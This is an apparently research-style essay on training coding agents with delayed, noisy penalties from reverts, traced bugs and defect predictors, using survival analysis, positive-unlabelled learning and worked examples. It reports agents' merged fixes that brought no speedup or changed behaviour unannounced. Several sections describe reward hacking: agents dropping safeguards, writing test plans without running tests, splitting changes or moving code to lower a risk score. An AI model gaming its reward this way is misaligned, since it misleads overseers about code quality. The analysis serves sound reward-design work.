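*Merged, Not Measured* rebuilt 30 of the agents' merged performance fixes and timed the code before and after each one. Nine fixes gave no significant speedup or made the code slower. The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines. In 14 of the 30 fixes, these tests revealed a change in behaviour that the description did not mention. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle.

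The paper mentions no reverts among the 30 fixes and only one later repair, though the researchers weren't looking for either. The repair corrected a search in the java-util library that could miss a key if the keys were inserted in descending order. Other faults could stay hidden much longer. One fix broke a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, but the fault appears only when more than 1,024 clients are active, so a small website might never encounter it.

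Another merged fix in the study was supposed to store audio data so that a program would not recompute it at every zoom. The code checks a field that it never sets, so it still recomputes everything for decoded audio. The owner merged the fix after four minutes. Users have little reason to complain, since the picture on screen is correct.

The researchers chose 30 small, self-contained fixes that they could run, rather than a random sample. They warn that the share without a gain may be higher in this group than among agents' performance fixes in general.

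### How much does silence lower the chance of harm?

Suppose a share *p* of merged changes is harmful, and a share *s* of the harmful ones will ever receive a flag. Let F(t) be the share of those flags that arrive within *t* days. To keep the formula simple, assume no false alarms.

By day *t*, a share psF(t) of all changes has a flag, which leaves 1 − psF(t) silent. The changes that are both harmful and silent make up p(1 − sF(t)). The chance that a silent change is harmful is therefore

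p(1 − sF(t)) / (1 − psF(t))

For 1,000 merged changes with p = 4% and s = 50%, this gives:

| Flags that have arrived | Flagged | Harmful, found later | Harmful, never found | Harmless | Chance that a silent change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 960 | 4.0% |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 20 | 960 | 3.0% |
| All | 20 | 0 | 20 | 960 | 2.0% |

Even unlimited waiting only halves the chance of harm. The 3.0% in the middle row means that 30 of the 40 harmful changes still count as good.

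Researchers in defect prediction often label a change as clean if no bug turns up within a fixed time. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* quotes Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who considered 90 days a good compromise between correct labels and up-to-date ones. In a project where the median bug takes 90 days to find, only half the flags have arrived by then. With s = 50%, waiting 90 days corrects the labels of only a quarter of the harmful changes.

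A laboratory can't calculate the chance of harm from its flags alone, because they give only the product ps, the share of all changes that ever receive a flag. That share is 2% in the table, but it would also be 2% if 2% of changes were harmful and people found every fault, or if 20% were harmful and people found one fault in ten. After all the flags had arrived, the chance that an unflagged change was harmful would be zero in the first case and 18% in the second.

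### Changes that are still being watched

The hazard ratios in the studies of agents' code come from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Survival analysis can also combine data on code changes that a laboratory has watched for different lengths of time.

Suppose a laboratory has tracked 1,000 merged changes, 500 for 90 days and 500 for only 30. In the first 30 days, ten changes in each group receive a flag. Another 14 of the remaining 490 older changes receive one by day 90.

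The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the chance of staying unflagged in each period, using only the changes still under watch, and multiplies the results:

S(90) = (1 − 20/1000) × (1 − 14/490) = 0.952

So an estimated 4.8% of changes receive a flag within 90 days. With exact dates, the method multiplies one factor of 1 − d/n for each day with a flag, where *d* is the number of flags that day and *n* is the number of changes still under watch just before. Simpler methods can go wrong in either direction:

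| Treatment of the recent changes | Estimated share flagged by day 90 |
|---|---|
| Count the 490 silent ones as good | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |
| Leave out the 490 silent ones but keep the ten flagged ones | 34 of 510 (6.7%) |
| Leave out all 500 | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |
| Kaplan–Meier | 4.8% |

The raw share of lines left unchanged can mislead in real data too. At the end of Xia and Miller's observation period, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged, but the agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. They found no clear difference between the two when they used a survival model that allowed for age and repository.

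Kaplan–Meier assumes that changes no longer being tracked are as likely to be flagged later as those still being tracked. This is reasonable if tracking ends early only because the changes are recent. It is less safe if a colleague has rewritten the code, since nobody can then find a fault in the old version. Suppose that, of 100 changes, ten are flagged in the first month and colleagues rewrite another 40 at the end of it. In the second month, five of the remaining 50 are flagged. If the laboratory treats the 40 as censored, the method estimates that 19% of changes are flagged within two months (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), but only 15 of the 100 actually were.

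Statisticians would call flags and rewrites competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the other. Xia and Miller used a competing-risks model because the first later commit to change a line, whether a bug fix or a new feature, ends that line's history. The 15% is the right figure for predicting how many penalties a laboratory will hand out. The 19% estimates how many flags there would have been without the rewrites, but it is correct only if the rewritten code was as good as the rest, and developers often rewrite code because it is bad.

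Survival analysis can also allow for changes that will never receive a flag. With u = ps for the share that ever will, the chance of staying unflagged until day *t* is

S(t) = 1 − uF(t)

The curve falls at first and then levels off at 1 − u. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because patients who never relapse also produce a level stretch. But a laboratory has to watch long enough to see the curve level off. For example, two projects might each have 10,000 changes. In the first, 200 changes will eventually be flagged, after an average of one year. In the second, 400 will be, after an average of two years. If the daily chance of a flag is constant for these changes, the first project will have 44 flags after 90 days and the second will have 46, and chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. After a year, the counts will be 126 and 157, and the projects will begin to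 look different.

### Delayed purchases

Advertisers face a similar problem on a shorter timescale. They want to predict which clicks on an advertisement will lead to a purchase or another "conversion", which can happen up to a month later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) combines two models, one that predicts whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and one that predicts how long the conversion will take. A click with no conversion yet counts as a failure if much more time has passed than the predicted delay, but has little influence on training if it is too early to tell.

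For code, let u(x) be the chance that a change *x* ever receives a flag. If the change has been silent for *t* days, the chance that a flag is still to come is

w = u(x)(1 − F(t)) / (1 − u(x)F(t))

*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes how to train such a model by alternating two steps. The first calculates *w* for every silent case. The second updates both models, treating each silent case as a fraction *w* of a success and 1 − *w* of a failure. For the shop, a success is a flag.

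Suppose the model initially gives the shop's cache a 30% chance of ever receiving a flag, with an average delay of 60 days. Chapelle assumed exponential delays, so that F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/60). The label then changes as follows:

| Date | Days after the merge | Weight as a flagged change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 0 | 30% |
| 1 April | 28 | 21% |
| 22 April | 49 | 16% |
| 23 April | 50 | 100%, because git blame links the fix to the agent |

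If the delay is exponential, a flag is most likely right after the merge. But the shop's change only reached customers on day 14, so the lack of customer complaints before then was not evidence that it worked. Yoshikawa and Imai criticise the same assumption in advertising, where real delays are often periodic and vary from case to case. Their model learns the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and it predicted conversions better than the exponential model on a real dataset. A laboratory could also measure the delay from the release instead of the merge.

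*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) trains a separate submodel for each period, such as day 1, day 2, days 3–7 and days 8–30. This might suit code well, because reverts in the first week tend to have different causes from reverts months later. The submodels for early periods could learn from recent changes, while those for later periods would learn only from changes old enough to have outcomes for those periods.

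An advertiser needs to predict only the purchases that will eventually appear in the records, but a fault can exist without anyone ever finding it. In the shop's example, *w* falls towards zero as time passes and nobody finds a fault, even if the cache is still causing customers to be charged old rates.

### Learning when only the failures have labels

Positive-unlabelled learning tries to account for undiscovered cases. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) uses a database of proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. The database listed known examples, but there was no list of proteins that don't do this, and any unlisted protein might be an undiscovered example. Code changes have the same structure if flagged changes are treated as the known harmful ones, since any silent change might also be harmful.

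The method starts with an ordinary classifier that learns to distinguish labelled examples from all the others. Call its output g(x), which for code is the chance that a change has a flag. Let *c* be the chance that a harmful change has a flag by the time of training. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions: only true positives have labels, and every positive is equally likely to have one. Then

P(harmful | x) = g(x) / c

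and for a change that is silent so far,

P(harmful | x, silent) = (1 − c)/c × g(x)/(1 − g(x))

With c = 50% and g(x) = 2%, the result is 2.0%, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Before all the flags have arrived, *c* is sF(t), and the formula matches the earlier one.

If every fault were equally likely to be found, undiscovered faults would do little damage to training. Dividing by *c* doesn't change which of two attempts has the higher estimated risk, as Elkan and Noto note. It raises every estimated risk by the same factor, and a larger penalty λ would have the same effect on training.

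The laboratory still needs *c* to work out the actual chance of harm. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the average of g(x) over the labelled examples. In a simulation where 20% of the positives had labels, 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 19.3%. But the method relies on positives that are easy to recognise, and harmful code usually looks much like harmless code. Suppose the true *c* is 50%, but even a perfect model gives harmful changes an average risk of only 10%. The average of g(x) would then be 5%, and the laboratory would use that as *c*. If 4% of its changes were harmful, it would conclude that 40% were.

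### Faults in code that few people use

The assumption that every fault is equally likely to be found is wrong for software, because people watch heavily used code more closely. In the earlier example, people find 80% of the faults in a checkout but only 20% of those in a yearly tax report. If both have the same number of changes, people find half of the faults overall.

| | Checkout | Tax report |
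|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 10% | 10% |
| Changes that ever receive a flag | 8% | 2% |
| Estimated harmful share, with c = 50% for both | 16% | 4% |
| Chance that a permanently silent change is harmful | 2.2% | 8.2% |

When no bug or revert has been reported yet, a change to the tax report is nearly four times as likely to be harmful as a change to the checkout, but the standard correction would make changes to the tax report look four times safer.

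*Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) found signs of a similar pattern in real code. It trained models on Firefox's source files, and the results suggested that undiscovered vulnerabilities are not randomly distributed among the files. If so, applying the same correction to every file is unlikely to work.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, let the chance of a label depend on known attributes of each case, such as which part of the shop a change affects. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) then showed how to use these chances in training, in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. If a fault in the tax report has a 20% chance of discovery, each flagged change counts as five harmful changes and minus four harmless ones. The minus four corrects for undiscovered faulty changes, which are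 otherwise counted as harmless. If 20 of 1,000 changes to the tax report have flags and 980 do not, this gives the correct totals of 100 harmful changes and 980 − 80 = 900 harmless ones.

But someone has to estimate the 20%. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods for such data either estimate these chances or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. For code, usage logs would help with the estimate, but they aren't enough, since the shop's price pages were busy and still nobody noticed the old exchange rates for weeks.

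### What to do with an open case

A lab that wants to train on 1 April has four options for the shop's cache. The table uses the earlier reward, R = T − λD, with T = 1 for passing the tests and λ = 1.

| Option | Reward on 1 April | After the fix on 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None yet | 0 |
| Count it as good and correct it later | 1 | 0, but the agent has already learned from the 1 |
| Weight it by the chance of a future flag | 0.79 | 0 |
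| Leave it out | None | None |

**Waiting** gives the most accurate labels but the oldest data. It can also bias the data if the laboratory waits only for changes with no reported bugs. *IRJIT* explains that a change can be labeled "defective" as soon as somebody finds a bug, but can be labeled "clean" only at the end of the waiting period. If the laboratory used every label as soon as it arrived, its first batches would contain only failures. It should hold back defective changes for as long as clean ones.

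**Counting a change as good until it is flagged** lets a lab train on recent changes, but some of the labels will be wrong. Advertising researchers call such errors "fake negatives", a term that *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) uses for clicks that will convert but have not done so yet. Some systems add a second, corrected copy when the conversion arrives, according to *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*. But the wrong copy stays in the data. If a lab did this with 100 code changes and 30 were eventually flagged, the data would contain 130 records, of which only 23% are flagged. The lab can recover the 30% rate by converting the model's predicted probability of a flag, *b*, into b/(1 − b).

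For a reward model, the laboratory can correct the old label and train again. An agent that has already learned from a reward of 1 is harder to correct, because a reward of 0 in late April would update a different version of the agent, with all the risks of stale data.

**Weighting** lets the laboratory train on recent changes without treating their outcomes as known. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, used importance weights to correct for labels that may still change, and their method outperformed an existing one in offline and live tests. When training an agent, however, a weight based only on the age of a change has no effect, because it lowers the reward of all unflagged changes of the same age equally, and subtracting the average reward cancels this out. The provisional penalty has to be larger for a risky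 cache than for a safe one. When a flag arrives, the full penalty should replace the provisional one, since adding the two would punish the agent twice.

A laboratory can safely leave out open cases if it excludes every change merged after a certain date. If it excludes only those with no failure so far, it overestimates the failure rate, as in the Kaplan–Meier example, where the estimate rose from 4.8% to 6.7%.

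### Silence in recent reward learning

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains reward models on signs of approval, such as a user copying a chatbot's answer. A satisfied user may copy nothing, so treating every uncopied answer as bad produces wrong labels. Some satisfied users are also more likely to copy than others, and the paper argues that ordinary positive-unlabelled learning fails for this reason. Reverts have the same two problems, but with failures instead of successes. A bad commit may not have been reverted, and some bad commits are more likely to be reverted than others.

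*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) studies a system that decides what information to remember about a user. The system can learn whether a piece of information was useful only if it stored it, and a label of 0 may later change to 1. Coding agents similarly get feedback from reverts and later bugs only on merged code, so even a perfect way to interpret the absence of reverts and bug reports would reveal nothing about their unmerged attempts.

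*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) examines how to decide how much to supply when demand is uncertain. If supplies run out, the seller knows only that demand was higher than supply. The paper shows that learning naively from such cases makes demand estimates too low, and it adds a substitute reward that pushes the system to supply more. Code that hasn't been reverted may be good or may have a bug nobody has found yet, so there is no equally simple substitute reward for it.

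### Checking silent changes at random

A random audit can determine how many faults remain undiscovered, which none of these methods can do from flags alone. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) includes such audits among the ways to obtain missing labels. It also explains why they are necessary. Late labels only make an estimate out of date if their arrival is unrelated to the outcome, but they bias it if bad outcomes are more likely to be reported than good ones. Reverts and traced bugs fall into the second case because they report only bad outcomes.

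Suppose that 20 of 1,000 old changes were correctly flagged as harmful. The laboratory picks 300 of the 980 unflagged changes at random, generates thorough tests for them, as *Merged, Not Measured* did, and finds faults in nine. That 3% rate suggests about 29 faulty changes among all 980. The total is then about 49 harmful changes, of which people had found 20, or 41%. Because the sample contained so few faults, the true share could be from 27% to 60%, and it would be lower if the tests missed some faults.

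An audit of this size can distinguish a project where people find half the faults from one where they find a tenth. If the laboratory samples heavily used and rarely used code separately, it can also estimate a separate chance of discovery for each, which the method of Bekker, Robberechts and Davis requires.

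## Can a defect predictor stand in for the late label?

A defect predictor estimates how risky a code change is as soon as it is written, so a lab could use the estimate as a penalty instead of waiting months for a revert or a bug report. The best predictors are accurate enough to help decide which changes need extra checks, but their estimates make a poor penalty because an agent can lower its predicted risk without writing safer code.

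### From features to a score

Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction, because the estimate is ready when the developer commits the change. *KG-Commit* (2026) traces the idea to work by Mockus and Weiss in 2000 and its modern form to a large study by Kamei and colleagues in 2013. That study established the standard features, which describe a change's size, its spread across the code, the history of its files and the author's experience. For the online shop's exchange-rate cache, they might look like this (the last two rows are invented):

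| Group | Typical features | The shop's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added and deleted | 4 added, 1 deleted |
| Spread | Number of files, and how evenly the edits are divided among them | 1 file |
| History | Earlier commits to these files, and how many people made them | 60 commits by 5 people |
| Experience | The author's earlier commits in the project | 20 commits |

Entropy is a common measure of how changed lines are spread across files. If a share pₖ of the changed lines is in file *k*, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a commit that changes 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. If all 60 lines were in one file, the entropy would be 0.

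To train a predictor, researchers usually take old commits, use SZZ to label the ones that introduced bugs, and fit a model to the labels. Whenever SZZ blames the wrong commit, the predictor learns from the error. One simple model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w* and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)))

Such a model would probably give the shop's cache a low risk score, since the agent changed only five lines in one file. None of the model's features records that the code never removes an old rate.

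### Predicting reverts

The same approach works for reverts. Yan and colleagues calculated 27 features for 125,241 commits in ten Java projects and trained a random forest on them. Its average AUC was 0.756. At the chosen alarm threshold, the model caught 22.2% of the reverted commits and falsely flagged 2.1% of the others. Since developers had reverted only 2.5% of all commits, its precision was about 21%. If a laboratory penalized every flagged commit, about four in five penalties would fall on commits that nobody reverted.

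Developers who inspected commits in order of predicted risk would find 74.6% of the reverted ones after reading 20% of all changed lines. But commits with more changed lines were less likely to be reverted, so the model can rank many small commits first. That 20% of lines may therefore include far more than 20% of the commits.

Predicted reverts are also a poor substitute for predicted bugs, because a variant of SZZ had traced bugs to only 1,223 of the 3,171 reverted commits.

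These results may be optimistic because Yan and colleagues split the commits into training and test sets at random, so the model could learn from commits made after the ones it had to predict. When they trained it on one project and tested it on another, the average AUC fell to about 0.65.

### Tests on later code

A more realistic test trains the predictor on old changes and applies it to newer ones. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) did this at Meta, training models on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and testing them on changes from July to early October 2023. Experts had identified the changes that caused serious incidents, so the labels did not depend on SZZ. In the test period, 305 of about 181,000 changes had caused a serious incident.

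The table shows what share of those 305 changes each model ranked among the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50%. StarBERT and iDiffLlama are Meta's own language models.

| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on features | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iDiffLlama, not fine-tuned for risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama, fine-tuned on past incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

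Reading the code helped the model only after fine-tuning on past incidents. The fine-tuned model also beat logistic regression in another part of the company, where it had seen none of the code. But incidents are so rare that even among the 10% of changes it ranked riskiest, only about one in 140 was harmful.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy at Amazon's Prime Video. The best model combined decision trees with 28 features of the changed code, such as its complexity and style violations. It found 79% of the commits that had caused incidents, with a precision of 93%, for an F1 of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model prompted with a few examples, reached an F1 of only 0.26.

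The Prime Video result needs a time-ordered test before anyone relies on it, because the researchers split the data at random. The data also contained only 149 risky commits. Logistic regression on the same data had an F1 of just 0.15, far below the tree model's. The gap could mean that the tree model found real patterns that logistic regression can't express, or that it recognised commits related to ones in its training data. The company had not yet tried the system on live deployments.

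### Risk scores at Meta

Meta uses its risk score to decide which changes may go ahead. It used to block most changes during busy periods such as the holidays to avoid outages, but in the winter of 2023 it blocked only the riskiest 16%. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that developers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter and that outages fell by 52%. These figures compare two winters, so other improvements may explain part of the drop in outages. By August 2025, the company had 19 uses for its risk tools (Meta, 2025).

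A newer use of the risk score is to let changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which combines the score with fixed rules and a language model that reads the code. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so both rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing.

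RADAR also uses late outcomes to control coding agents without training them. Meta's agent RACER follows prepared instructions called runbooks, one for each kind of task. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if the runbook has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has a low revert rate. If it meets those conditions, its changes qualify when their risk scores are in the safest 50%, compared with the safest 20% for other AI sources. A runbook whose changes keep getting reverted can no longer skip review, even if another runbook makes identical changes.

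### What the merge reveals about agents' code

Information available at merge has so far only weakly predicted whether an agent's pull request will later need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared PRs that later needed a fix with the others and found almost no difference in review time, number of commits, number of review items or amount of code changed after the first version.

The number of commits predicted a verified fix only in comparisons of PRs within the same repository that controlled for the number of files. A PR with ten times as many commits then had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. On this scale, a PR with three commits has about 1.7 times the odds of a PR with one. Perhaps difficult tasks take more commits and also produce more bugs. If so, an agent that combined its commits into one before submitting would remove the warning sign without preventing any bugs.

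Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether, where and when later commits would modify agents' files, for any reason. Their model of the code could hardly predict which lines would change, with an AUC of 0.55. Ranking the lines by length did as well. Predicting which of four periods a change would fall into was also difficult, with an average F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A penalty from such a model would give an agent little information about what to write differently.

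Training also requires comparing attempts at the same task, which is harder than any comparison these studies made. When an agent makes eight attempts at one task, they all have the same author and mostly change the same files, so features of the author and files do little to distinguish them. Yet these features provide much of a predictor's accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' data, features of the developer alone gave an AUC of 0.69, the same as features of the change. A predictor could therefore rank commits from a whole project well and still be no better than chance at choosing between two solutions to the same task.

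### The newest labels are the worst

A predictor gives an immediate estimate for a new change, but the labels that train it still arrive late. Suppose a project merges 1,000 changes a month, and 40 of them will eventually be flagged, half within 90 days. If the daily chance of a flag is constant for these 40, about 37 of the changes merged a year ago have been flagged by now, but only about 4 of those merged last month. If the project switched to a new agent last month, a predictor trained to count unflagged changes as successes would rate the new agent's code as nearly nine times safer.

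The methods for missing labels reduce this error. Waiting also reduces it but makes the training data older. The characteristics of bug-introducing changes also shift over time, as McIntosh and Kamei found in a 2018 study that *KG-Commit* cites. A predictor is therefore likely to be least reliable for the newest agents, the ones a laboratory wants to train. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* cites tests on eleven datasets in which prediction models performed worse as the delay grew.

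Acting on the score also changes which outcomes people can observe. Suppose the shop's staff carefully check and repair every change with a predicted risk above 20%. Those changes then cause few bugs, and a predictor trained on those outcomes will rate similar code as safe. The staff can avoid this by labeling the original version of each change with what they find during the extra checks.

### When may a score replace an outcome?

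In medicine, a surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, such as blood pressure for strokes. It can replace the outcome in judging a treatment only if it carries the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. For code, let *a* be the change that the agent writes, S its risk score and Y whether it causes harm. The condition is

P(Y | S, a) = P(Y | S)

for every change the agent might learn to write. In other words, two changes with the same score must be equally likely to cause harm, whatever else differs between them. Accuracy on past changes doesn't guarantee this.

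Suppose a predictor for the shop estimates bug risk only from the number of changed lines. In the shop's history, the risk of a bug was 2% plus half a percentage point per changed line, so the predictor uses that formula. The agent can write the cache with or without code that removes old rates. Both versions pass the tests, and the reward is 1 minus the predicted risk.

| | Rates never expire | Rates expire after an hour |
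|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 5 | 12 |
| Predicted risk | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Reward | 0.955 | 0.920 |
| Actual chance of a bug | 60% | 5% |

At first, the agent writes each version half the time. The average predicted risk is 6.25%, and the average actual risk is 32.5%. Training favours the shorter version because it gets a higher reward. Once the agent always writes that version, the predicted risk falls to 4.5% and the actual risk rises to 60%.

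The formula may have been accurate for the shop's past changes. Long changes had more bugs because they usually did more, and nobody was leaving out safeguards to lower a score. Training gives the agent a reason to leave them out, so the old relationship between length and risk no longer holds.

Making the penalty smaller may not help. In its usual form, the training method GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass the tests, and their rewards differ only because the predictor penalizes the four long ones. After this scaling, the short attempts get +1 and the long ones −1, even if the penalty is cut to a hundredth of its size.

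An agent trained with a predictor of reverts might instead learn to add unnecessary code, because developers were less likely to revert longer commits.

Better features reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kurup and colleagues could leave out all measures of size and spread without losing accuracy, but other features are just as easy to manipulate. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), Meta's tool advises the author of a risky change to write a more thorough test plan, make smaller changes and get two reviewers. This is sensible for people, who usually test more when they write a longer plan. But an agent trained on the score could write a long plan without running any of the tests, or divide one risky change into several that each look safe.

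A language model that reads the code might detect that the rates never expire. But it would still underestimate some faults, and training would favour code that contains them.

### Penalty, provisional penalty or trigger

The simplest way to use a predictor is to subtract its estimate from the reward:

R = T − λp

Here *p* is the predicted risk, and T and λ are defined as before. The agent gets immediate feedback on every attempt, but training also rewards it for exploiting the predictor's errors.

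The estimate also has to be a realistic probability. Because incidents were rare, Abreu and colleagues trained their models on data with only five harmless changes for each harmful one. This doesn't harm the ranking, but it makes the raw scores far too high. A score of 50% that is correct for the training data corresponds to a real risk of about 1%.

A laboratory could instead treat the predicted risk as provisional and correct it once the real outcome is known. The difficulty is that only merged attempts have outcomes. If the laboratory picks one of the eight attempts at random for merging, it can correct for this by using *p* for the seven others and

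p + 8(D − p)

for the merged one, where D is 1 if the change turns out to be harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the agent writes the cache without expiry 1,000 times. The predictor expects 45 harmful versions. Of the 125 that the team merges, 75 turn out to be harmful, where the predictor expected about 5.6. Eight times the difference is 555, and adding the original 45 gives the correct total of 600.

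This works on average if somebody eventually finds every fault. But each correction is eight times as large as an ordinary penalty, which makes training noisier. Few teams would merge a random attempt instead of the best one, and the corrections arrive after the agent has changed. It is safer to use them to retrain the predictor and to check whether the actual rate of harm falls along with the predicted rate. If only the predicted rate falls, the agent is probably exploiting the predictor.

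The third option is to keep the score out of the reward and use it to choose which changes get extra tests or review. The reward then depends on what those checks find. At the rates Meta measured, about 17 of every 10,000 changes cause a serious incident, and the 1,000 changes with the highest risk scores include seven of those 17. Penalizing all 1,000 would affect 993 harmless changes. Checking them takes time, but a harmless change that passes keeps its full reward. For the shop, an extra test could move the program's clock forward by a day and check whether the program fetches a new rate.

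Even a trigger can reward a low score, because code that nobody checks can't fail the check. The shop's line-counting predictor would send the longer, safer cache for testing and let the faulty one through. The laboratory therefore needs to check some low-scoring changes at random and give more weight to the faults it finds there:

R = T − λF/c

*F* is 1 if the laboratory checks the change and finds a fault, and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the chance that it checks a change with that score. If it checks every high-scoring change but only one in ten low-scoring ones, a fault found in a low-scoring change carries ten times the penalty. The average penalty for a faulty change is then the same at every score, so the agent gains nothing on average by lowering a change's predicted risk.

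## How much wrong attribution can a negative reward stand?

A penalty can still improve an agent when half of the flags are wrong, as long as wrong flags are equally likely whatever code the agent writes, but training then needs several times as many examples. Errors that depend on the agent's choices are more harmful, because the agent can increase its reward by avoiding code that tends to be wrongly flagged instead of avoiding faults.

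### The same error rates for every change

Suppose each flag costs one point, and change *a* has a chance p(a) of being harmful. A harmful change gets a flag with probability *s*, the sensitivity, and a harmless one with probability *f*, the false alarm rate. The expected reward is

−s·p(a) − f·(1 − p(a)) = −f − (s − f)·p(a)

The term −*f* is the same for every change, so it disappears when training subtracts the average reward. This leaves the correct penalty multiplied by *s* − *f*. If *s* and *f* are constant, the average update points in the same direction as with perfect labels but is smaller by that factor.

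With s = 50% and f = 2%, the factor is 0.48. In the previous section, one version of the shop's cache had a 60% chance of a bug and the other had a 5% chance. Perfect labels would give them expected rewards of −0.60 and −0.05, while these flags give −0.308 and −0.044. The safer version still gets the higher reward, but by 0.26 instead of 0.55.

If *s* is below *f*, the factor is negative and training favours harmful code. Accidental flags are unlikely to cause this, since they fall on harmful changes too. It would happen in a project where people mainly undo good changes. For example, customers might complain about a new check that rejects incomplete addresses, leading the team to revert it, while nobody traces lost parcels to the version without the check.

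### The cost in data

Suppose 4% of an agent's merged changes are harmful. With the same *s* and *f*, 2% of all changes get a correct flag and 1.92% get a false one, so precision is 51%.

A laboratory now trains a new version that causes harm in only 3% of its changes. The share of flagged changes falls from 3.92% to 3.44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about

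n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

merged changes from each version, where q₁ and q₂ are the two shares of flagged changes. The last row of the table uses the rates from the earlier example of tracing bugs with SZZ.

| Labels | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision at 4% harm | Changes needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5,300 |
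| Every fault found, some false alarms | 100% | 2% | 68% | 8,400 |
| Half the faults found, no false alarms | 50% | 0% | 100% | 10,800 |
| Half the faults found, some false alarms | 50% | 2% | 51% | 24,000 |
| SZZ tracing example | 34% | 6% | 19% | 130,000 |

A team that merges 1,000 changes a month would need four years to collect 24,000 from each of the two versions. A company that merges 30,000 a day would need less than two days, plus the wait for the outcomes. Training is more demanding than this comparison because it also requires identifying which of the agent's many habits made the difference.

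### Error rates that the agent can change

In real projects, *s* and *f* vary from one change to another. The expected reward is then

−f(a) − (s(a) − f(a))·p(a)

and the agent can raise it by changing any of the three quantities. Suppose the shop's agent can put the same code either in a busy file or in a new one. Developers fix something in the busy file every week, so SZZ often blames harmless edits there. Few people touch the new file, so it attracts fewer false alarms, but people also trace fewer real faults to it. These rates are invented:

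| | Busy file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 4% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 6% | 1% |
| Expected penalty | 0.078 | 0.022 |

Moving the code saves the agent 0.056 points per change. If the agent stayed in the busy file and stopped making mistakes, it would save only 0.018 points, because the false alarms would continue. The new file would remain the better choice for the agent until the chance of harm there reached 23%.

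False alarms matter so much because most changes are harmless. At a 4% harm rate, with s = 50% and f = 2%, lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point reduces the expected penalty twice as much as lowering the harm rate by one point.

If the agent sometimes creates a new file and those attempts score better on average, training will make new files more common, whether or not they suit the project. This can happen without the agent reasoning about how the reward is assigned.

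### Experiments with random errors

No published experiment has tested these effects with reverts or traced bugs. The closest evidence comes from training on mathematics and short programs, where researchers can deliberately add errors to an automatic checker. The checker may then accept a bad answer, which is like missing a harmful change, or reject a good one, which is like blaming a harmless change.

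Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the factor s − f for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. The table converts their error rates to the terms used here and gives averages over five runs.

| Bad answers rejected (*s*) | Good answers rejected (*f*) | s − f | Solved after training |
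|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the formula closely, including the collapse when the factor turns negative. In the two rows with a factor of 0.3, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones, and Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting bad answers is especially dangerous.

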